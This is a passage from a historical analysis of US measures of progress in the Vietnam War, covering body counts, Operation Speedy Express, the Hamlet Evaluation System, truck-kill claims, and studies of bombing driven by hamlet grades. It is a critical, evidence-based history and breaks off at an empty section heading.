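Of the generals who replied to Kinnard's survey, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress". MIT Technology Review reports that only 2%, which would be two or three people, considered the body count a valid way to measure progress. It presents this as the view of "America's generals", but Kinnard asked only those who had commanded in Vietnam.

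The 61% figure is about whether the counts were accurate, and the 2% figure is about whether they measured progress. Kinnard later described the first result more loosely, telling the Washington Post that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated". The original wording, "often inflated", describes how often units exaggerated but not by how much, so they might typically have added 5% or doubled the number.

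History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general's written comment, "Many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief," meaning their removal from command. Another general said he had never trusted the reports of one of his division commanders. A third shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. Arguments about the accuracy of the counts leave out those deaths.

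Kinnard's questionnaire had a 64% response rate, and the generals who answered "often inflated" were 39% of everyone he asked. If every general who didn't respond agreed with them, the true share would be 75%. If none did, it would still be 39%, which is a large share of an army's senior commanders.

Their testimony is useful evidence because they had handled the reports and been promoted under the system that produced them. But they answered after the last American combat units had left, when a general might well have preferred to blame the failed war on other people's counting. The survey can't show what each of them believed in 1967 or whether he objected at the time.

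In the same survey, 57% of the generals thought the South Vietnamese army was adequate and had a better than even chance of holding out, but it collapsed the next year. The generals' evidence is strongest on what they had seen for themselves, such as how subordinates reported, and weaker on what would have won the war.

### Operation Speedy Express

The 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969 under Major General Julian Ewell, who was enthusiastic about body counts. The operation centred on Kien Hoa, a densely populated province where the Viet Cong had long been strong. Buckley (1972) examined military and hospital records and interviewed villagers and officials for *Pacification's Deadly Price*, a Newsweek investigation.

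The division reported killing 10,899 enemy. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported dead. Type Investigations (2008) puts American deaths at 267, or one for every 41 reported enemy dead. The division's 8,000 infantrymen rarely made contact with the enemy, so it relied on 50 artillery pieces, 50 helicopters and 3,381 air strikes. In March alone it reported more than 3,000 kills, which its magazine called the largest monthly total for any American division in the war.

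The division and MACV had explanations for the missing weapons. One officer said that Americans had shot the Viet Cong before they could reach their weapons, which Buckley called highly implausible. A senior officer said that helicopter crews often caught unarmed enemy in open fields, but villagers repeatedly told Buckley that the people in the fields had been farmers at work. MACV's spokesman said that many guerrillas had no firearm of their own. Buckley called this false, citing overwhelming evidence that nearly all the Viet Cong were well armed.

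An American official with long experience of the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the dead were noncombatants. The Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, a term that can include the wounded. A soldier who had taken part wrote to Westmoreland in 1970 that the killing amounted to "a My Lai each month for over a year". American troops had massacred more than 500 civilians at My Lai in 1968.

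The number of captured weapons cannot by itself show how many civilians died. If 5,000 of the counted dead were civilians, the remaining 5,899 fighters would still amount to about eight for every captured weapon. Either more of the dead were civilians, some of the reported deaths never happened, or many weapons were lost in the mud or carried off by survivors. The division also took 2,579 prisoners, more than three times the number of captured weapons, so it was clearly detaining many people without guns as well as killing them.

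Hospital records give a more independent view. During the operation, the civilian hospital in the provincial capital, Ben Tre, treated 1,431 people wounded by American or allied fire and 451 wounded by the Viet Cong. In March, the month of the record body count, the figures were 343 and 25, a ratio of about 14 to one, compared with less than three to one over the rest of the operation. The hospital served only a small part of the province, and many of the wounded never reached it, so its records are a poor basis for estimating the total. But they suggest that civilians fared worst in the month when the body count was highest.

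The operation succeeded by one measure of control. South Vietnamese troops set up outposts behind the bombardment, and the Viet Cong's share of the province fell from 45% to 24%. Officials counted about 120,000 people as newly pacified, but many had lost their homes and land, and the province's coconut trees had been shattered. John Paul Vann, a leading pacification official who arrived at the end of the operation, found that the division had alienated the people of the delta.

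General Creighton Abrams, who had replaced Westmoreland, reportedly believed that population security was a better measure than the body count. But he promoted Ewell and called the performance of Ewell's division "magnificent". Officers deciding what to pursue would have learned more from that promotion than from Abrams's views on measurement.

### The dispute over enemy strength

Judging whether the war had reached the crossover point also required knowing how many fighters the enemy had and how many were joining. Military intelligence calls an account of an enemy's units and numbers an order of battle. In 1967 the CIA and MACV argued over the order of battle for the communist forces in South Vietnam.

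Regular units were easier to count. The Viet Cong also had rural militias, many of them part-time, and the CIA and MACV disagreed over their number and whether to include them in estimates of enemy strength. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued for a much higher total than MACV would accept. MACV prevailed in the short term. Its position had some logic, since a villager who stood guard at night was not equivalent to a trained infantryman, but the same villager was included in the body count if he died in a firefight.

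An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose MACV lists 250,000 enemy soldiers and leaves out 150,000 militiamen. In a year, Americans and their allies kill 60,000 of the listed soldiers and 40,000 militiamen, while 80,000 recruits join the listed units. An analyst who subtracts all 100,000 dead from the list gets 250,000 − 100,000 + 80,000 = 230,000, so the enemy appears to be shrinking and the crossover point appears to have passed. The listed units have in fact grown to 250,000 − 60,000 + 80,000 = 270,000. Even though every body was counted correctly, the estimate is wrong because the analyst subtracted dead militiamen from a list that never included them. Including dead civilians in the count would make the error larger.

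The strength figures also had political uses. In a master's thesis, *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, Travis (1990) identifies them and the hamlet scores as the two most common measures of progress. He argues that both became less accurate as political pressure on American leaders increased, and that officials were misinforming the public, "knowingly or not". The qualification matters because a low figure could result from either an honest dispute about militiamen or a deliberate effort to keep the total down.

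Adams believed that the effort was deliberate. In 1982 he was a consultant on a CBS documentary that accused intelligence officers under Westmoreland of manipulating the estimates to make the war look closer to being won. Westmoreland sued for $120 million. CBS subpoenaed Kinnard's questionnaires to support its defence, and Kinnard hired lawyers to protect his respondents. The parties settled in 1985, before the jury reached a verdict.

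### An enemy that chose its fights

The enemy largely decided when to fight, which would have been a problem even with an accurate body count and an agreed order of battle. According to an Army operational report Daddis cites, the enemy started 88% of the fighting against American forces, nearly half of it with ambushes. Of more than 900 communist ground assaults in 1966, only 44 involved a battalion or more.

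American commanders knew how hard it was to force a battle. Major General William DePuy of the 1st Infantry Division described sending out a small force as bait, with a larger one ready nearby. If the enemy did not want to fight, he said, "the jungle goes off in 360 directions". In the autumn of 1966 he took charge of Operation Attleboro, near the Cambodian border. It involved 18 American battalions, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and DePuy was extremely satisfied. But the Viet Cong had stopped fighting after the first week of November and withdrawn towards Cambodia. They returned when he left, and they kept their political hold on the province.

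This control over the fighting let the enemy bring its losses back below the crossover point. Suppose that the enemy loses 10,000 men a month, spread evenly over all the fighting, and can replace 7,000. It is past the crossover point and shrinking. If it starts 88% of the fights and then halves its own attacks, its losses in those fights fall from 8,800 to 4,400, while its losses in fights that the Americans start stay at 1,200. The total is now 5,600, fewer than it can replace, so it can rebuild for as long as it likes before increasing its attacks again.

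The example overstates the enemy's control, because troops can't always avoid bombs and shells by refusing battle. If Askonas is right that bombs and shells accounted for the largest share of the count, the enemy could limit only part of its losses. Still, he thinks the two things Westmoreland misjudged most badly were this control and the number of deaths the enemy would accept. Hanoi eventually admitted losing a million men, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Body Counts* (2022).

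Even an accurate monthly count was therefore ambiguous. A high count might mean that American tactics were working or that the enemy felt strong enough to attack, and a low one might mean that the enemy was beaten or was resting in Cambodia. Siebert's superiors could have read his brigade's low count as failure, when it may have meant that the villages were quiet. Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on counterinsurgency, warned that counts of enemy attacks had the same problem. Attacks might decline because the government had taken control, or because the insurgents had such a firm political hold that they no longer needed to fight.

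### More than 180 measures and no agreed theory of success

The body count was one of many measures the Army used in Vietnam. MACV's monthly progress reports also covered force ratios, enemy attacks, air sorties, lost weapons, the security of roads and bases, and control of the population. Askonas puts the total at more than 180 metrics, which computers in Saigon processed day and night. Daddis wrote his study partly to correct the many histories that describe the body count as the Army's main or only measure of success.

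Daddis writes that MACV measured everything "and, in a real sense, measured nothing". He argues that all this information helped so little mainly because few American officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and because MACV never agreed on how it expected to win. A body count was a sensible measure for a battle against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but it did little to show whether insurgents were losing control of a delta village. Because MACV never decided which of these mattered more, its staff could not rank the measures.

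This revises the common story without overturning it, because officers in the field had good reason to think that their superiors would judge them by the body count, even though headquarters had many measures. Daddis uses the political scientist Scott Gartner's idea of a "dominant indicator". A battlefield produces more information than anyone can absorb, so an organisation judges itself by a few figures. Daddis presents evidence that the body count became such a figure for field units after the battle of the Ia Drang valley in November 1965. The 1st Cavalry Division won a presidential citation for that campaign, and no battalion commander could hope for similar fame by spending a year on one village.

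The Army had precedents for counting the dead. Daddis notes that armies fighting battles of attrition, such as Verdun in the First World War, often used casualties as their main yardstick. Not every commander in Vietnam cared about the number. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet. He still rose to a higher command in Vietnam, so a high count can't have been essential for promotion. But his division held the "Best of the Pack" contest at some stage, and a platoon leader with a negative score may have worried about it even if his commander was indifferent.

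Askonas accepts that the count did serious damage in the field. He cites Goodhart's law and suggests that the number would have stayed valuable if MACV could have collected it in complete secrecy. Secrecy would have removed the incentive to inflate the count or to shoot farmers, but Westmoreland still would not have known how many militiamen to include in the order of battle, or whether a quiet month meant victory.

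People inside the government made this point during the war. In March 1966 an Army study group, working for the chief of staff, concluded that the war would be won or lost in the villages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised McNamara to restrict the study to those who needed to know of it. General Victor Krulak of the Marines wrote to McNamara that the number of Viet Cong killed could be "a dubious index of success", since killing them might also devastate friendly areas. That June, after eight days of briefings, the vice president of the National Academy of Sciences told McNamara that destroying the enemy's main units did little to pacify the countryside.

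McNamara came to share many of these doubts. He told Johnson in November 1965 that the economic, political and pacification situations had not substantially changed, and in September 1966 that progress in pacification was "negligible". Late that year he argued that, even if the attrition figures were accurate, MACV looked increasingly unlikely to break the enemy's morale. These statements fit poorly with Yankelovich's fourth step, the belief that what is hard to measure does not exist.

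Yet McNamara kept asking for body counts. When he visited one division in October 1966, he complained that its count was lower than another unit's. The division's officers had probably not seen his memos to the president, so they could judge what he wanted only from his questions.

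## What system documents show about hamlet scores and truck kills

The body count measured the fighting, but McNamara also wanted to measure who controlled the countryside, and in October 1966 he asked the CIA for a way to do it. Young's *Computing War Narratives* (2017) recounts that the CIA received the request on a Monday and McNamara approved its proposal that Friday. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* reports that a team of three then designed and programmed the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) in two weeks to meet his deadline of 1 January 1967. The HES graded the security and development of South Vietnam's hamlets every month.

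The US military soon used computers on another problem, the trucks that supplied communist forces along the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos. Pilots and gunship crews reported how many trucks they had destroyed. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) measured something much closer to the war's purpose than a count of bodies or trucks, but it relied far more on judgement.

### Eighteen grades for every hamlet

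A hamlet was a subdivision of a village and could have from 50 to 20,000 residents. District advisers graded the hamlets. They were American officers who worked alongside South Vietnamese district chiefs. Belcher counts 235 districts and 11,355 hamlets, so the average adviser had 48 to grade each month. Advisers sent their worksheets to the province, which forwarded them to Saigon, where clerks put each hamlet's data on a punch card.

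The adviser gave each hamlet a grade from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. The manuals and file descriptions in NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, from the US National Archives, divide these into six groups:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activity | Village guerrilla unit; outside forces; military incidents |
| Viet Cong political activity | Hamlet organisation; village organisation; subversive acts |
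| Friendly security | Hamlet defence plan; help from outside forces; internal security |
| Government and politics | Management; response to popular wishes; information work |
| Health, education and welfare | Medical services; schooling; welfare |
| Economic development | Self-help; public works; economic programmes |

The first nine indicators made up the security score and the other nine the development score. The worksheet defined each grade. For economic programmes, E meant that none had started, C that basic programmes were under way and people were interested, and A that most were well advanced in response to popular demand. The adviser also stated how confident he was in each group of grades. He did not grade hamlets under Viet Cong control, which the system recorded as "VC".

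The Army's own study of the system found that only 16 of 39 advisers visited at least 80% of their hamlets, and 13 visited fewer than 60%. This contradicts Belcher, who writes that advisers visited every hamlet every month. Advisers visited the smallest share of hamlets in districts they considered insecure, where the security grades were most in doubt. In those districts, 7 of 11 advisers visited fewer than 60%.

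### Scoring one hamlet

The computer calculated a hamlet's overall grade by converting its 18 letter grades to numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaging them. An average of at least 4.5 was an A, at least 3.5 a B, at least 2.5 a C and at least 1.5 a D.

The HES manual gives the example of a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development:

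- Security: (3 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 9 = 37/9 = 4.11, a B
- Development: (2 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 9 = 17/9 = 1.89, a D
- Overall: (37 + 17) / 18 = 3.00, a C

The manual classed A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure" and D and E hamlets as contested. Analysts calculated the relatively secure share of the population by dividing the number of people in A, B and C hamlets by the total population.

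If the two sets of grades were reversed, so that the hamlet had good clinics and schools but mostly Ds and Es for security, its overall score would still be 3.00 and its residents would still count as relatively secure. But monthly reports also gave the security and development scores separately, so a careful reader could notice the difference. There was also a case for including development, since NARA's history of the system suggests that the overall score may have measured lasting progress better than earlier reports that concentrated on military protection.

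The cut-off between C and D could magnify small changes. In an invented district, 3,000 people live in a B hamlet, 2,000 in a D hamlet and 1,000 in a hamlet under Viet Cong control, so 50% of the population is relatively secure. The D hamlet has 44 points, an average of 2.44. If a new footbridge raises its public works grade from D to C, the hamlet gains one point, its average reaches 2.50 and it becomes a C. The district's relatively secure share then rises to 83%.

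Moving people could have a similar effect. If the 1,000 people in the Viet Cong hamlet fled to a camp in the B hamlet, the secure share would rise from 50% to 67%, although the government had gained no ground. This mattered because the war had left about three million South Vietnamese homeless by 1967, according to Daddis.

### The Army's test of the system

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a private research company, to test the system. The resulting *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, by Pool, Fowler and colleagues, appeared in May 1968 and is known as ACG 60F. It separates reliability (whether different observers give similar ratings) from validity (whether the ratings are true). The researchers tested only reliability, because they had no independent standard of pacification against which to check validity.

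Teams of American officers and civilians interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University also interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The only local condition the students had been briefed on was general security. The researchers turned the interviews into three sets of grades, one from the residents' answers, one from the hamlet chiefs' answers and one from the analysts' own judgement of both. They then calculated the correlation between each set and the advisers' grades, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

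| Compared with advisers' grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.53 means that one set of grades accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. For the analysts' development grades, the figure is only 2%. The advisers' overall grades were within one letter of the residents' grades 68.9% of the time, but chance alone would have produced a rate of 66.8%, since most grades clustered around B and C.

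Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound" for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. They called it a reasonably reliable way to estimate security trends but were less sure about development. They also warned against relying on individual indicators for a single hamlet. The advisers were more optimistic than the other sources about development but not about security.

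Some features of the test made the system look worse than it was. The interviewers' grades also contained errors, which lower any correlation. The sample left out hamlets graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong because they were too dangerous to visit. Advisers and interviewers would probably have agreed more easily on which hamlets were very good or very bad than on whether a hamlet was a B or a C.

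Other features made the hamlet scores look more reliable. Three-quarters of the advisers named the district chief as a source, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs, so when an adviser's grade matched a hamlet chief's, he may have been repeating what the chief had told him. The analysts' grades were not independent either, because they had to fall within the range set by the residents and chiefs.

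The interviewers rated each hamlet only once, so the conclusion about trends rests more on an argument than on the test. Pool and colleagues reasoned that an adviser who always rated hamlets half a grade too high would still report changes correctly. That is true if his bias stays constant. But when the Army revised the form in mid-1967, the share of districts reporting changed grades rose from between 30% and 70% in the preceding months to between 68% and 91%, depending on the region. Conditions in the countryside are unlikely to have become so much more changeable in June, so a comparison of May with July would have reflected the new form as well as the war.

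### Why advisers might report progress

Belcher writes that superiors pressed advisers to show improvement, which gave them a reason to overstate it. Pool and colleagues looked for this effect and found little of it. Every province official they interviewed denied using a district's HES progress to judge its adviser. Only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would receive his grades. Two said a Vietnamese district chief had pressed them to change a grade, and both said they had refused.

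Few officers would admit to shading a report, even anonymously, so the researchers also examined how grades changed during each adviser's tour. The advisers made the most changes in their fifth month, when they raised slightly more grades than they lowered, but grades did not rise steadily towards the end of the tour. The researchers acknowledged that declines might be going unreported.

The grades may have been fairly honest because, like the Chicago census in Campbell's example, they did not yet matter much. At most regional headquarters, a captain or major read the HES report and used it mainly for briefings. Pool and colleagues warned that advisers might take greater emphasis on HES as a call to show progress, and recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead. Their evidence dates from the system's first year, so it doesn't cover the later period when officials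 in Washington quoted the scores to defend the war.

Even honest advisers had trouble with the form, and 28 of the 40 found it difficult to express what they saw in its terms. Some gave a hamlet an E for medical care because no American medical team visited, even though a government clinic was five kilometres away. Others pointed out that the form had no place for private schools or for the population's loyalty to the government. The advisers spent an average of 12 hours a month consolidating and grading their information, which is about 15 minutes per hamlet in a district with 48 hamlets.

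Advisers with language training seemed to do better. Their grades agreed with the analysts' in 14 of 16 districts, compared with 6 of 12 for those without it. The grades also agreed in all nine districts that had a civilian adviser, compared with 11 of the other 19. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the Army could have improved the scores by training its officers as well as by redesigning the form.

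### Taking the grade away from the adviser

Because the Army's test had shown that advisers did not all apply the same standard, the revised system, HES 70, had them report facts and left the grading to a computer. Data collection began in July 1969, and HES 70 replaced the original system in 1970. Advisers answered multiple-choice questions, some monthly and others quarterly. One question was whether enemy forces taxed goods moving to or from the village, with the choices "no", "sporadically" and "regularly". Another was whether the largest local guerrilla unit was about the size of a squad, a platoon or something larger.

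The computer combined the answers into 19 aspects of pacification, such as enemy military presence, law enforcement and public health, and then into broader scores and an overall grade. The designers based the weights on experts' judgements and used Bayesian probability analysis to convert those judgements into grades. This method starts with a probability for each possible grade and updates it according to how likely the reported answers would be if that grade were correct.

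An invented example with only two possible grades, B and D, shows how this works. Before seeing any answers, the computer treats the two as equally likely. Experts judge that guerrillas regularly tax goods in 10% of B hamlets and 60% of D hamlets. They also judge that police are present day and night in 70% of B hamlets and 20% of D hamlets. An adviser reports both regular taxation and police day and night. If the two answers are independent within each grade, the probability of a B is

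(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.035/0.095 = 37%

The probability of a D is 63%, so the hamlet gets a D. Under the old system, an adviser might have given an E for the taxation and an A for the police, which average out to a C. The Bayesian method gives more weight to the taxation because the experts consider it better at distinguishing a bad hamlet from a good one.

Uniform scoring gave two hamlets with identical answers the same grade, whichever officer had filled in the form. It also made the system harder to game, because an adviser could no longer choose the grade directly. But he still supplied the answers, and some were impossible to know. For one question, he had to say what share of the village's secret Viet Cong organisation friendly intelligence had identified, with choices such as 10–40% and 41–90%. To answer correctly, he needed to know how many members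 nobody had identified. If the experts' weights were wrong, uniform scoring would also repeat the error in every hamlet.

In January 1971 the Pentagon changed the scoring again to give more weight to political factors, including terrorism and the Viet Cong's organisation. When the American advisers left in 1972, South Vietnamese officials took over the reporting, so the government was then measuring its own control. The last data are from January 1974.

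President Nixon's White House also doubted reports of progress in the countryside. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, set up the Vietnam Special Studies Group to produce independent assessments. NARA's files include the group's separate scoring of HES data. This scoring used only about ten of the answers, combined three months of data at a time, and sorted hamlets into categories such as government control, Viet Cong control and influence by both sides. In some categories, signs of the Viet Cong in a hamlet or its village blocked a finding of government control, whereas in the original average a new school could make up for a guerrilla tax collector. The group still depended on the advisers' answers, so it could change how they were weighted but could not correct any errors in them.

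### The case for the scores and the case against

HES had advantages over the long narrative reports that advisers had previously written, which few commanders read. In 1962 an official in the Kennedy administration complained that observers gave very different accounts of the war, probably because they had seen different parts of the country. HES used the same questions for every hamlet and kept the answers. A team from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency concluded in 1972 that HES was well designed despite having been rushed.

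Some later analysts have considered the hamlet scoring system the best of its kind. Young cites Ben Connable, an analyst of wartime assessment, as saying that it remains the "gold standard" in counterinsurgency. Researchers still use the data to study the effects of bombing, and some have called for similar scoring in Afghanistan. Young also cites Connable's estimate that the system produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month, which made it valuable to historians but was more than any commander could have read.

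Belcher criticizes the system more fundamentally, arguing that it turned advisers into "embodied sensors" who learned to see a hamlet as a set of conditions to grade. He calls reducing village life to stored data a form of "epistemic violence", meaning harm done through the way people are known and described. Young similarly describes the computer as a bureaucratic mediator that turned a complicated insurgency into an orderly story.

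This criticism is too broad as a general objection to data, since a census or a hospital register also reduces people to entries. Belcher notes that the designers wanted standard forms partly to counter the racism of American officers, who often dismissed Vietnamese colleagues as lazy or devious. His criticism is more persuasive about particular omissions. The original form recorded whether the government had responded to popular wishes but not whether people wanted that government. It recorded a family's flight to a camp through refugee and welfare figures, which could improve if the camp was well run. An officer who filled in 48 of these forms a month had little reason to ask about anything else.

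The Army's test supports a narrower conclusion than either side drew. The security grades were informative, especially when analysts averaged them over many hamlets. The development grades looked just as precise but agreed with other observers' ratings only slightly better than chance, which makes them close to the arbitrary numbers in Yankelovich's second step. The overall grade combined the two, so someone who saw only that grade could not tell which part was reliable.

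### From sensor to truck kill

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths, much of it under jungle, that North Vietnam used to move troops and supplies south. In 1966 a group of scientists advising McNamara proposed using electronic sensors to detect this traffic. The resulting system, Igloo White, guided a series of bombing campaigns named Commando Hunt from November 1968 until 1972.

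Aircraft dropped sensors in lines beside the roads. Some hung in trees and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Both kinds sent radio signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. IBM computers there recorded which sensors had gone off and when, and analysts used the sequence to identify a convoy and predict where it would go.

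Suppose three sensors 500 metres apart go off at 22:00, 22:02 and 22:04. The convoy is moving at 250 metres a minute, or 15 kilometres an hour, and should reach a point three kilometres beyond the last sensor at 22:16. Controllers could send a fighter-bomber to that point or direct a gunship to search the road. The most successful truck hunters were AC-130 gunships, transport aircraft fitted with cannon and night-vision equipment.

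The sensors detected trucks but did not show whether one had been destroyed. Aircrews usually judged that from what they saw in the dark from thousands of feet up, such as a fire, an explosion or shells striking a vehicle. For much of the campaign, a truck counted as destroyed if a gunship's 40-millimetre cannon hit it directly. American troops could rarely go into Laos to check. Daylight reconnaissance flights found far fewer wrecks than claimed kills, and airmen joked that a "great Laotian truck eater" consumed the rest. But the North Vietnamese cleared wrecks from the roads and salvaged parts, so a missing wreck did not disprove a claim.

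In the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks. A 1971 Senate report, quoted in Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, *The Closed World*, found that a year's claimed truck kills greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

This comparison is damaging but not conclusive, because North Vietnam was importing trucks from the Soviet Union and China. The number destroyed in a year cannot exceed the trucks on hand at the start plus those that arrive, minus those left at the end. The number damaged has no such limit, because mechanics can repair a truck and a gunship can hit it again. A total that combines destroyed and damaged trucks is therefore a poor measure of how many North Vietnam had lost.

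The Air Force also doubted the claims, and in 1971 it had a gunship fire on parked trucks in South Vietnam. It found that trucks could still be repairable after hits that crews would have claimed as kills. Before the next dry season, it tightened the rules so that a truck generally had to burn or explode to count as destroyed, while a hit alone counted only as damage. Claims for 1971–72 fell to about 10,000 trucks. The new rules cannot explain the whole drop, because that total also included damaged trucks, and stronger air defences had made the gunships' work more dangerous.

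Officials also discounted the claims informally. Many Air Force officers reportedly took off about 30%, and some intelligence analysts in Washington took off as much as 75%. A claim of 20,000 trucks would fall to about 14,000 under the first discount and to as few as 5,000 under the second. Nobody had the independent count of wrecks needed to choose between them.

Even an exact count of destroyed trucks would not have shown how much material reached the South. North Vietnam could send more trucks than it needed and accept the losses, or move supplies by river, pipeline and porter. On 30 March 1972, as the last Commando Hunt campaign was ending, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery.

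## What statistical studies show about bombing by score and killing for reward

From 1970, American planners used South Vietnam's hamlet grades to help decide where to bomb, which later let two economists estimate the bombing's effects. Political scientists have used the same records to study where each side killed civilians. Other researchers have examined Colombia's army, where some soldiers murdered civilians to collect rewards offered for combat kills. None of these studies tests an AI system, but they measure some effects of scores and rewards that officers' testimony can only suggest.

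### Two hamlets on either side of a line

Comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones would be misleading, because planners sent aircraft where they thought the Viet Cong were strong. The bombed hamlets would have had more guerrillas even if the bombs had no effect. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) avoids this problem by using a quirk of the computer program that graded the hamlets.

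The program turned advisers' answers into 19 scores, each from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). It rounded any fractional scores to whole numbers, then combined the scores two or three at a time into an overall grade. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. The overall grade was the only one planners received for each hamlet.

Suppose two hamlets, North and South, are graded on only two scores, enemy military presence and law enforcement. North has 3.80 and 3.51. Both round to 4, so North gets a 4, which is a B. South has 3.80 and 3.49. Its law enforcement score rounds to 3, the average of 4 and 3 is 3.5, and the program rounds that down to 3, which is a C. The hamlets are practically identical, but a planner sees a B and a C. If aircraft then bomb South more often and the guerrillas grow stronger there than in North, the bombing is a likely cause.

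A single pair could differ by chance, so the method needs many hamlets. Suppose there are 1,000 like North and 1,000 like South. Strikes land near the North group in 25% of months and near the South group in 30%. Later, 35% of the North group and 40% of the South group have a guerrilla squad. Since the groups were alike before the bombing, the extra five percentage points of bombing caused the extra five points in the share of hamlets with a squad. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and it works here because rounding separated the groups as if at random. The bombing rates are close to the real ones for hamlets just above and just below the line between B and C.

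Advisers could hardly have moved a hamlet into another grade on purpose, because the fractional scores never left the computer and the probabilities behind them were classified. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the scores from advisers' answers, which survived on computer tapes because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and from probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The tables came from a survey of field officers that began, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme and averaged the rest. Slightly different survey answers could have put a borderline hamlet in another grade.

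Whether a hamlet fell just above or just below a line seems to have been a matter of chance, since hamlets on either side had similar histories, including similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks back to 1964. Falling just below a line raised the share of months with strikes in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28%. In 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a line made no detectable difference. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grade affected where ground troops, naval forces, militias or development teams went.

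### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin report most of their results as the effect of going from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in 26% of months. Their data combine air strikes with artillery fire, but they attribute the effects mainly to air strikes because the grade did not change what ground troops did.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change with average bombing |
|---|---|---|
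| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
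| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Falling below a line raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, and the figures in the table multiply the effects of that small difference by about six. This scaling assumes that each additional strike does as much harm as the one before. The margins of error are also wide. For guerrilla squads, the 95% range runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic groups narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

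The bombing also lowered the hamlet's next grade, which made further bombing more likely. A planner who saw a hamlet fall from B to C to D could have taken each drop as proof that the last strike was justified, even though the strike had helped cause the drop.

Village guerrilla squads were made up of local part-timers, so Viet Cong units moving in from elsewhere can't fully explain the increase. Dell and Querubin think that anger over civilian casualties drove much of the recruitment. Half the bombs dropped by the common F-105 bomber landed more than 447 feet from the target. Lost livelihoods may have mattered too, but the economic damage appeared later and was less clear. The study found no significant effect on hamlet populations, although some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily.

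The same advisers whose answers produced the grades also reported most of these outcomes. An adviser might have reported fewer Viet Cong to show that the bombing was working, or more to justify it. Other sources show the same pattern, however. American military records list more ground operations and attacks near the more heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on. Vietnamese interviewers, who surveyed residents separately, heard more reports of Viet Cong terrorism in hamlets just below a line.

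About 81% of the observations lie near the line between A and B or between B and C, so the evidence comes mostly from fairly secure places. At the line between C and D, hamlets on both sides had about a 50% chance of being hit in a given month, so there was almost no difference in bombing to study. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade. If planners knew that a village held a Viet Cong headquarters, they would have bombed the village whatever its grade, and those strikes may have had different effects.

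Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about Vietnam using a different method, finding that bombing in September 1969 shifted control towards the Viet Cong in the following months. Dell and Querubin criticise the method because it used earlier insurgent activity to predict the bombing, and that activity could also have affected later control directly. The result doesn't hold for every war. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, which Dell and Querubin cite, found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

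Dell and Querubin measured the harm done by bombing, which even perfectly accurate grades would not have prevented. If officials had used the grades to allocate teachers instead, the same method might have revealed a benefit. But the grades did make it easier to bomb places planners knew little about. Corps commanders planned most strikes in advance to fill a quota, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to current intelligence. Until 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before allotting a strike. As the air war grew, the military simplified this process so it could allot more strikes.

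In Vietnam, the US Army tracked body counts, ammunition used and kill ratios, while the Marines tracked pacification. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the two services' regions. Those on the Marines' side had better schooling and health care and suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks. In surveys over a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The main comparison covers only 302 hamlets. The Marines also used smaller units and less firepower, so the comparison can't show how much the choice of measures mattered.

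### What the hamlet records show about violence

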